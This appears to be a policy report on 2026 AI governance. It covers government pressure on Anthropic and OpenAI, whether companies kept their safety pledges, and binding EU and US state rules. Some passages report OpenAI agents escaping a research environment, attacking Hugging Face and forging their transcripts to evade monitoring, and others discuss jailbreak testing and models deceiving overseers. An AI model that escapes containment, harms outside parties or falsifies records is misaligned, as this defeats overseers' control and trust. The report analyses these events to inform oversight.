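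In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance in New York, told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would overlook unrelated violations of insurance law if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. The test is whether a reasonable person would understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's tone and legal powers, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

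A challenger therefore has to prove both that the government made a threat and that it was targeting speech. The 2026 episodes provide much stronger evidence of a threat than of an intent to target speech.

| Episode | Was there a threat? | Was it aimed at speech? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to Anthropic on 12 June | Yes: a 90-minute deadline, then a binding order the same day | Doubtful, unless officials were punishing the company for its views | Uncertain, probably for the government |
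| Request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 | Implied at most, by what had just happened to Anthropic | Little sign of it | The challenge would probably fail |
| Kessler's warning to the industry | Yes, in general terms | No, it concerned the release of models | The challenge would probably fail |
| Supply-chain designations | Yes, and the government carried it out | Judge Lin found retaliation for public criticism | Split between two courts |

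Fear of cyberattacks gave officials a reason for the June calls that was unrelated to anyone's opinions. Anthropic could argue in response that supplying a model is itself a form of expression. Courts have treated published computer code as speech, and Fable 5 also wrote essays and answered questions about politics, all of which stopped on 12 June. A court that accepted this argument would ask why the government had to shut off the whole model to prevent it from finding software flaws. But a court might equally decide that the government was regulating a dangerous tool, whatever else the tool could write.

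The other possible answer is that the cyber risk was a pretext. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes, according to Tom's Hardware. But Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The administration said this was because no other model had passed the bar set by Mythos. Judge Lin's finding about the designations would help Anthropic show a pattern, but different officials signed the June letter and had a specific security report.

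Emil Michael, whom the Cato Institute describes as vice chair of the White House's "Super Intelligence Task Force", made a more explicit threat. Cato reports him saying that the executive would probably impose export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". On its own, this is like Kessler's warning. It would be much stronger evidence if officials later restricted a company that had criticised them, because "cooperate" could mean keeping quiet as easily as sharing a model.

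Even with a good claim, OpenAI had little reason to sue, because it accepted the government's request and was able to release its model generally. Its customers would struggle to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that social media users could not sue because they had not shown that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own judgement, had caused their losses. After the NRA's case returned to the lower courts, an appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

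## Whether companies keep voluntary promises

Officials have seldom used this kind of pressure to enforce the pledges companies signed in 2023 and 2024, so keeping them has mostly been up to the companies. Several groups of researchers have checked whether companies kept their pledges, nearly always by reading what the companies published about themselves.

### Scores for the White House commitments

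The most detailed check covers the White House commitments of 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. A company earned a point if its own public documents up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team settled the rest, and attributed many of the disagreements to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

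The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The commitment to label AI-generated sound and images slightly inflates this average. Companies scored 92% on it, but half of the 16 got those points automatically because they made no models that produce either. Without that commitment, the average would be about 47%.

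Results were worse on several indicators relevant to hacking. Seven companies showed that their own staff had red-teamed a model, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered every risk the commitment lists, including cyber capability. Only those two also showed evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor. Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses in a model.

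Weight security scored lowest of the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results because they score Palantir, a data-analysis company, inconsistently. Their text lists it among eleven companies that scored zero, but their table gives it full marks. No other company met more than two of the three indicators: a secure environment for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Among the large model developers, only Anthropic described an insider-threat programme.

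A zero in this study means that the researchers found no evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has reasons not to describe it. Those reasons only partly excuse zeros on the three indicators about model weights, because at least one company published enough to earn the point on each.

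Awarded points can also be misleading. Salesforce counted its bug bounty programme towards the commitments but did not specify whether the programme covered its AI systems, so Wang and colleagues withheld the point. Salesforce might have earned it by stating on its website that the programme did cover them, and nobody would have checked whether that was true.

The scores also don't show whether the pledge changed what companies do, since the study has no scores from before they signed. All 16 companies report what their models can do, but this also helps them market the models. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the early signatories' practices fitted the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. Membership may have helped, because the forum publishes guidance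 on carrying out such commitments, or careful companies may be more likely to join.

In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories directly what they had done, and six answered. Wang and colleagues describe the results as broadly similar, with evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and safety research but less progress on sharing information and letting outsiders report flaws.

### The frameworks promised at Seoul

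The Seoul commitments of 2024 included one publicly verifiable promise, to publish a safety framework before the February 2025 summit in France. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had failed to do so, including all three Chinese ones: Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai.

Some of the promised frameworks were still missing more than a year after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, found no framework at Mistral or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai). Neither company had kept this promise, though Z.ai may still take precautions, since Chinese developers also work under national AI rules.

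*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published against 65 weighted criteria, which covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The scores were low, which the researchers think may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. More worryingly, they found that many commitments are too vague for anyone to determine whether a company has kept them. A company with no proven breaches may therefore still have broken its commitments.

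*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes three ways for a reviewer to assess whether a company has kept its commitments. The reviewer can grade each commitment as the company wrote it, which leaves a lot to interpretation. The reviewer can also judge how mature the company's processes are. In the third method, the company first turns its commitments into specific controls, which the reviewer then checks. If a framework promised to restrict access to model weights, for example, a control might require two named employees to approve every copy, and the reviewer could compare the approvals with the access logs. Controls are also easier for staff to follow than vague requirements, so writing them could improve compliance. But the company, or a firm it hires, would choose the controls and could choose ones that are easy to meet.

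### The safety ratings of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3. Anthropic led with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

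Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed. Some of the 37 indicators also have little to do with promises to governments, such as whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

The index offers no better evidence on weight security than the 2025 study. The institute says companies rarely disclose what they invest in protecting weights, so it looks instead at how they assess the cyber risks of their models. It also has to assume that official company reports are truthful.

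OpenAI's rating shows how much this approach can miss. The index ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because it runs a broad range of tests and works with outside testers. Yet if CyberScoop's account of the Hugging Face attack is right, OpenAI's agents had started misbehaving in its research environment weeks before the institute finished collecting evidence. The index does criticise the whole industry for paying too little attention to the risks of internal use. OpenAI had disclosed that outsiders finished testing a model only after the company had used it widely in-house for some time.

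### The retreat from promises to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the most demanding promise in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause even if it had to do so alone. Under version 3.0 it will only consider a pause, and its decision depends on what competitors do.

Other companies have also loosened their commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind has effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, and Meta has also backed away from its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative.

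There is a serious argument for making a pause depend on what competitors do. If one careful developer stops and three others carry on, companies that take fewer precautions will still develop the dangerous capability. But every developer can reason this way, and if they all do, nobody stops. One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks in general.

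The new policies are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. All four companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do. But a company breaks that promise only if it goes ahead with such a model, and none of the four has announced doing so. Each company sets its own thresholds, so it could also avoid a breach by raising them.

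By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. Their support depended on well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopping at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to pause first, and the proposals didn't define what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

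The index attributes the February retreat partly to competition, so government pressure doesn't seem to have caused it. But governments had given companies little reason to keep the promise. The Seoul text had no penalty, and federal policy at the time focused on removing obstacles to AI development. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon that month had no known link to the pause pledge.

### Delays and withheld models

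Companies also withheld or delayed models in 2026. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April, two months before Executive Order 14409 set up a federal review. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of Astra.

The Astra delay is a rare case in which a promise to stop took effect, since OpenAI's framework restricted further work on a Critical model. The delay is fairly good evidence that OpenAI took its own rule seriously, but weaker evidence that it fully complied, because OpenAI judged its own safeguards and no outsider could overrule it.

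Government influence varied from case to case:

- **Mythos Preview:** Anthropic appears to have made this decision without a government request, though a limited release was also good publicity.
- **Fable 5:** Anthropic took the model offline in June because of a legal order, so the episode reveals nothing about voluntary compliance.
- **GPT-5.6:** OpenAI staged the release at the government's request, two weeks after officials had shown what they could do to a competitor.
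- **Astra:** OpenAI's own framework, the embarrassment of the Hugging Face attack and the new federal review all gave it reasons to slow down, and outsiders can't separate them.

The Seoul commitments were in place during both the retreat in February and the restraint later in the year, so they can't explain the difference by themselves. In between, Mythos Preview had made the danger much more concrete, and the government had become willing to use its other powers. These changes came within about two months of each other, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

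### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Older voluntary schemes offer a longer record. In 1989, five years after the deadly accident at Bhopal in India, the main US chemical trade association started Responsible Care to repair the industry's public image. Members agreed to codes of practice on health, safety and the environment.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used the programme to test two opposing predictions. Supporters of self-regulation expected membership to make good environmental practice a norm that companies would follow, while critics expected companies to behave opportunistically if nobody could punish them. The results favoured the critics, and King and Lenox concluded that opportunism can overcome even strong pressure to conform and that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

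Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains why self-regulation schemes are fragile. The whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so a company can free ride, benefiting from its competitors' precautions while saving money on its own. A scheme can also suffer from adverse selection, where the companies with the worst records have the most to gain from being known as members, and from moral hazard, where members take less care because outsiders can't see what they do. AI developers face similar incentives. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, there were calls to regulate all of OpenAI's competitors too.

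The chemical industry did become cleaner over the years. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency. The industry's defenders replied in the same article that, since the study, Responsible Care had replaced its old codes with a modernised management system and added a mandatory security programme that included third-party verification.

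King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report had credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. He is not a neutral judge of his own influence, but the timing fits his account. The industry announced outside verification within about two years of the study's publication.

### The Secure by Design pledge

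CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* of May 2024 is a closer comparison because it concerns software security, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed both it and the White House commitments. Software makers that sign the pledge promise a good-faith effort towards seven goals and agree to document their progress publicly within a year. The goals are more concrete than most AI commitments, and include reducing default passwords and getting more customers to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

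Many companies signed CISA's secure-by-design pledge, but few had reported measurable progress after about six months. Easterly, in *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, counted 68 signatories at the launch and more than 250 later, while she was still CISA's director. At about six months there were 248, according to The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*. Cable, a CISA adviser, said in the interview that perhaps 15 reports showed concrete, measurable progress. No company had yet reached the end of its year under the pledge, so it was too early to call this a failure.

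The first 68 companies had until May 2025 to report. A month later, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed reports from only ten companies, so at most 15% of the first group appeared there. The list was probably incomplete, since Cable had counted more than ten reports the previous autumn. CISA states on the same page that it neither enforces the pledge nor verifies whether companies keep it.

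Some signatories made real changes. In The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge*, Amazon reported that nearly 700,000 cloud customers had enrolled in multi-factor authentication for the first time since April 2024. Fortinet turned on automatic updates for its entry-level security devices. It is less clear how much of this the pledge caused. Fortinet had met many of the goals before it signed, Sophos already required multi-factor authentication for all users, and Amazon's count starts the month before the pledge launched.

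Cable said CISA would probably not remove companies that failed to report, because it wanted customers to be able to see that they had not reported. CISA also planned to have an independent civil-society organisation judge progress, so that it would not both run the pledge and assess it. Bugcrowd, a security company that sells services to help companies meet one of the seven goals, complained that many signatories had shown no tangible public progress after six months. It thought that lasting change might require regulation or procurement standards.

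### Conditions that went with compliance

| Scheme | Outside check | Published results | Penalty | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No check on whether companies comply | Required by one of the eight commitments | None | Average of 53%, with 17% or 23% on weight security |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | None required | Companies had to publish their frameworks | None | Eight of 20 companies missed the deadline, and four large developers later weakened pause pledges |
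| Responsible Care | Third-party verification of security by 2002 | Outside researchers published an assessment in 2000 | No explicit sanctions in the period studied | Opportunism in the period studied, stronger rules afterwards |
| Secure by Design, 2024 | None by CISA, which planned an independent review | Companies had to report within a year | None | Reports from ten companies on CISA's page in June 2025 |

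According to King, effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of government regulation, evaluate compliance clearly and impartially (often through third parties), and give members a forum for changing the rules. Four schemes with different aims allow only a rough check of his list.

Publishing results seems to help mainly by making failures visible. Anyone could count the missing Seoul frameworks, but nobody outside the companies knows how many protect their model weights well. Visibility alone did not produce high compliance. Eight companies missed the Seoul deadline, and few software makers appeared on CISA's page. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require companies to report after a fixed period, such as six months, on what they did for each commitment and whether they changed anything because of it.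 Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments with its actions.

The evidence for outside checks is somewhat better. Responsible Care's members accepted outside checks after the program had done badly without sanctions. OpenAI and Anthropic, the first two companies to agree to government testing, also scored highest on the White House commitments, but they may already have been more careful than other companies.

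In 2026, quick changes in company behaviour were most clearly associated with a credible threat of law or sanctions. CAISI's testing agreements grew from two companies to five on 5 May, around the time journalists reported that the administration was considering mandatory reviews. OpenAI accepted a staged release soon after the export controls on Anthropic. The timing suggests a link in both cases, but the companies may have had other motives. Such threats also make companies do what officials want at the time, which may differ from what the companies promised in public. As far as the public record shows, none of the officials involved in the June episode asked Anthropic to restore its pause pledge.

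## What binding rules require for the same risks

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have turned some of these voluntary promises into law. All four make large developers assess severe risks, including cyberattacks, and explain how they reduce those risks. Only the EU's law lets officials demand that a developer withdraw a dangerous model, and none of the four specifies how well a safeguard against hacking must work.

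### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. According to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the rules apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and the developer has to notify the European Commission of such a model. That threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's 2023 order, so the EU rules cover many models well behind the frontier.

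The Commission can also designate a smaller model based on its capabilities. An alert from a panel of independent scientists can lead to a designation. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of the panel is enough to send an alert. The EU could therefore designate a small model that is unusually good at hacking. CMS notes that the Act's recitals specifically mention offensive cyber capability as a systemic risk.

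Developers of these models have four duties under *Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document the tests.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use.
- They must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, "without undue delay".
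- They must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The last duty concerns people who try to steal or break into the model itself. Attacks that use the model fall under the general duty to reduce systemic risks. Article 55 does not mention classifiers, refusals or identity checks.

### How the Code of Practice treats hacking

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a more detailed way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties apply either way, and a developer that has not signed must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not, so it has to show its own means of compliance. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Developers have a stronger incentive to sign the code than they had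 to sign the White House pledges, because a company that refuses still has the legal duties.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter lists "cyber offence" among four risks that every signatory must assess. The category covers models that could enable large, sophisticated attacks, for example by automating the discovery of flaws or lowering the skill an attacker needs. Signatories define their own levels of risk and decide which they will accept. According to CMS, they must finish the whole assessment two weeks before putting a model on the EU market, and may release the model only if they find the risk acceptable and expect it to stay that way.

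The companies made a similar promise in Seoul, where they also set their own thresholds, but a regulator can now ask for the evidence and disagree with the conclusion.

Of all these rules, the Code comes closest to naming the safeguards that developers use against criminals. Its examples include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse some requests, and giving access to vetted users first, but each signatory chooses its own measures. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the Code requires signatories to protect model weights throughout the model's lifecycle, against insiders as well as outside attackers.

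The rules on outside testing are less clear than officials suggest. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts. But the European Commission's *Recital 114* refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. The Code normally calls for independent evaluators, so Virkkunen's description fits companies that signed it better than those that did not.

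### What the Commission can do

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models for testing, require corrective measures and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

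Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine. Before asking a developer to add safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern. The article sets no such condition for a withdrawal, although any measure must be "necessary and appropriate".

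A further regulation took effect on 10 August 2026. It covers how developers give the Commission access to models, how the Commission picks outside experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings before any fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. These procedures are a large improvement for companies over the US approach in June, when officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to respond and did not describe the threat. They also make it harder for the Commission to act in an emergency.

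The AI Office may struggle to use its powers fully. Before those powers took effect, it had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promises a new EU capacity for evaluating models, including their hacking ability, but the Commission does not expect it to be ready until 2027. The plan also promises guidance to help European organisations access advanced models for defence.

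### The information requests of August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). About ten companies with the most advanced models got questions about safety and about 20 got questions about copyright, Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside testing should work.

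Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. The EU can question any developer that sells in its market, whereas the White House accord has only American signatories. Virkkunen said in the same interview that a company should not put a system on the market if it considers that system very dangerous. Ministers elsewhere voice similar expectations, but she can follow hers with a binding request.

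The AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The office sent the two companies more questions on 6 November, while it was still analysing replies to its first requests. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it wants to know how many incidents there were, what happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies changed afterwards.

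Both companies had reported incidents to the office, as the Act requires. But Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, partly because companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the matter as an investigation of the two companies, but that description of the legal procedure seems premature. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters in November that information requests always come first and that it was "also possible" to open investigations.

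The companies may also have a legal defence. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and some lawyers argue that this puts testing outside the Commission's authority. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the EU will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example.

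Article 55 of the Act covers risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, which favours the Commission. But it applies to general-purpose models as the Act defines them, and an unreleased research model may not be one. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from a model that OpenAI used only internally, which would be hard for the Commission to bring under the Act. GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model involved, would be easier to include if European customers already had access to it.

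### Three state laws with one template

California was the first US state to act, with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature later amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini. Its requirements for audits and a published safety framework take effect a year later. Congress has considered proposals to override such state laws.

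The three laws share definitions, thresholds and structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers of such models with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, so a small company would avoid most of them even if its model were exceptionally good at hacking.

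A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights and manages risks from its internal use of models. It must also publish a transparency report with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use.

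Developers in Illinois and New York have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while those in California have 15 days. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation, which CMS calls "hardly a major disincentive". Illinois and New York allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. The 2023 White House commitments had the same weakness, and none of these laws addressed it until Illinois acted. Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with parts of the problem. SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. Neither bill had become law when Illinois acted,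 and Latham & Watkins (2026) found no equivalent of the Illinois audit in California or New York law.

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's payment to the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to verification.

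The White House accord leaves all of these points open. Under the Illinois rule, Anthropic might have to choose an auditor other than Accenture, since a joint business group could count as a financial interest. The Act does not define "financial interest", so a court may have to decide.

### What the state laws leave out

Under the Illinois Act, an auditor checks whether a company has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own framework. The auditor does not decide whether the framework is strict enough. Akerman compares the law to federal securities rules, under which companies disclose information and buyers judge it for themselves.

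The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow for cyberattacks. It requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, and the model must carry out the attack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang used a model to write exploits but directed the attack itself, this clause would probably not apply, however great the damage. A developer could therefore argue that its framework does not have to cover most customer misuse, even though such misuse is the main reason for classifiers and trusted access.

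The definition also includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user, which fits the summer's incidents better. Yet even the attack on Hugging Face might not have been reportable, because nobody is known to have died or been injured and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to evade monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI's agents had learned to forge their transcripts, so it is debatable whether this clause applied.

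The Illinois Act has a similar gap for stolen weights. It requires developers to report a theft to the state only if it results in death or bodily injury, even if the stolen model has strong hacking ability. The EU's Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the theft of its weights.

The state laws do make a company's own promises enforceable. If a company promises a classifier in its framework and then switches it off, the Illinois attorney general can seek a penalty. The Federal Trade Commission would have to prove that customers were misled, but the attorney general would not. However, the company can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could have used this process to drop its promise to pause. As under the FTC Act, vague promises are also safer for a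 company than precise ones.

### Voluntary and binding rules side by side

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) calls the federal framework under Executive Order 14409 "voluntary, but operationally consequential". The table compares this framework and the accord with the binding rules.

| | Order 14409 framework | White House accord | EU AI Act and Code | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
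| Trigger | Cyber capability above a classified threshold | A company signs | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Same as California and New York |
| Cyber safeguard | None in the published order | Controls to stop models hacking "in unintended ways" | Measures that reduce systemic risk, with examples in the Code | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Whatever the developer's framework promises |
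| Checking | Government tests, if the developer agrees | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | AI Office can demand documents and access to models | No regular outside audit | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| Publicity | Framework and results unpublished | No duty to publish audits | Information given to the AI Office is confidential | Public frameworks and transparency reports | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
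| Sanction | None in the order | None | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and possible withdrawal of the model | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Speed of revision | Officials can change it at any time | Companies can change it at any time | Slow for the Act, faster for the Code | Slow for the law, 30 days' notice or less for a company's framework | Same as California and New York |

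The federal framework was ready 62 days after Trump signed the order, while Illinois's audit duty will start about 18 months after its law was signed. If the cyber time horizon kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate the UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, it would grow about 14-fold in that time. The state laws can accommodate some of this growth because they let developers update their own thresholds and safeguards, whereas a statute that required a particular classifier might be out of date before the first audit.

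### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a US developer with annual revenue of $30 billion trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. In the developer's own tests, the model breaks into well-defended networks without human help. The developer's classifier misses many dangerous requests. The developer wants to start selling the model worldwide on 1 March 2028, without releasing it to partners first. This example assumes the rules stay as they were in late 2026.

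Under the voluntary US route, the developer asks whether the model is covered and gives the government access on 31 January, 30 days before the launch. Testers find the weak classifier and ask the company to wait, but it can refuse. If the company signed the accord, its board committee can tell managers to fix the classifier, but no outsider can force the committee to act. To stop the launch, officials need a power outside the order, such as the export controls they used against Anthropic.

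In the EU, the developer must notify the Commission because the model is 30 times over the threshold. If the developer signed the Code, it must finish its risk assessment by 16 February and may release the model in the EU only if it judges the risk acceptable. It does not need an official's approval. The AI Office can demand the test results and access to the model, but is unlikely to complete an evaluation in two weeks.

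If the office later finds a serious risk, the Commission can ask the developer to improve the classifier or to withdraw the model from the EU. Refusing could cost the developer up to $900 million. The Commission can therefore stop sales in the EU, most likely after they have begun, but the developer could still sell the model elsewhere.

**Illinois.** The developer has filed a disclosure statement with the state and published its framework. On 1 March it publishes a transparency report and releases the model. The Act gives state officials no power to block the release on the ground that the model is dangerous. If the developer promised in its framework to use a classifier that catches 95% of dangerous requests, and this one catches 60%, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, which the company earns in about 18 minutes. If the developer gave no figure in its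 framework, the weak classifier may not violate the Act.

If the developer canceled the launch and used the model only internally, the 30 days under the federal order would never begin. If the model then escaped, the Commission would have to rely on its disputed reading of the AI Act. Illinois would still get the developer's regular summaries of risks from internal use, but its officials could not order the developer to stop using the model.

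## The case for voluntary expectations and the case for a statute

By late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and members of both parties in Congress wanted some kind of federal law on frontier models. Their proposals ranged from requiring companies to publish their safety plans to barring them from releasing a model until officials had approved it. Many of the usual arguments against a statute apply only to the strict proposals.

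### Approval before release

On 6 May 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was studying an order under which companies would release models only "after they've been proven safe", as drugs are. *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready* (Bailey, 2026) reports that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had backed away from the idea by that evening.

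Ball, who helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, objects mainly because he doubts that a single licensing body could deal with all the kinds of risk a general-purpose model can pose. He also expects the AI industry and its opponents to put political pressure on such a body, which would hold a great deal of power over a technology that the whole economy uses.

Congress could narrow an approval requirement to hacking and a few other dangers, but officials would still have to decide what counts as proof of safety. Bailey points out that drug regulators deal with stable, well-understood products, whereas AI systems keep changing and may behave differently in use than they did in tests.

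Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants independent oversight before release, based on a safety case in which the developer states a claim, the evidence for it, the assumptions behind it and what remains uncertain. For a model with cyber safeguards, the claim might be that unvetted customers cannot get a working exploit. The evidence might be 1,000 hours of failed jailbreak attempts, with the assumption that no attacker will spend much longer trying. A reviewer could then challenge that assumption. The group concedes that safety cases cannot stop dangerous abilities from spreading through published research or unauthorised copying.

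### Arguments for staying voluntary

In its four-page policy framework of March 2026, the administration favours uniform national rules and prefers existing agencies to a new AI regulator, according to The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The administration is also sceptical of detailed rules that add costs without a clear benefit.

Companies can revise their own rules within weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reports that by 18 November, four months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it had cut its research clusters off from the internet, had its strongest models try to break out of them, and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development or use. The main House bill on frontier safety, introduced ten days after the attack ended, was still being rewritten at the end of November.

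But a company can weaken its rules just as quickly, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. A statute can also leave the technical details to an agency or the companies. Congress could require developers to keep their agents contained during tests, for example, and let an agency update the list of acceptable methods every few months.

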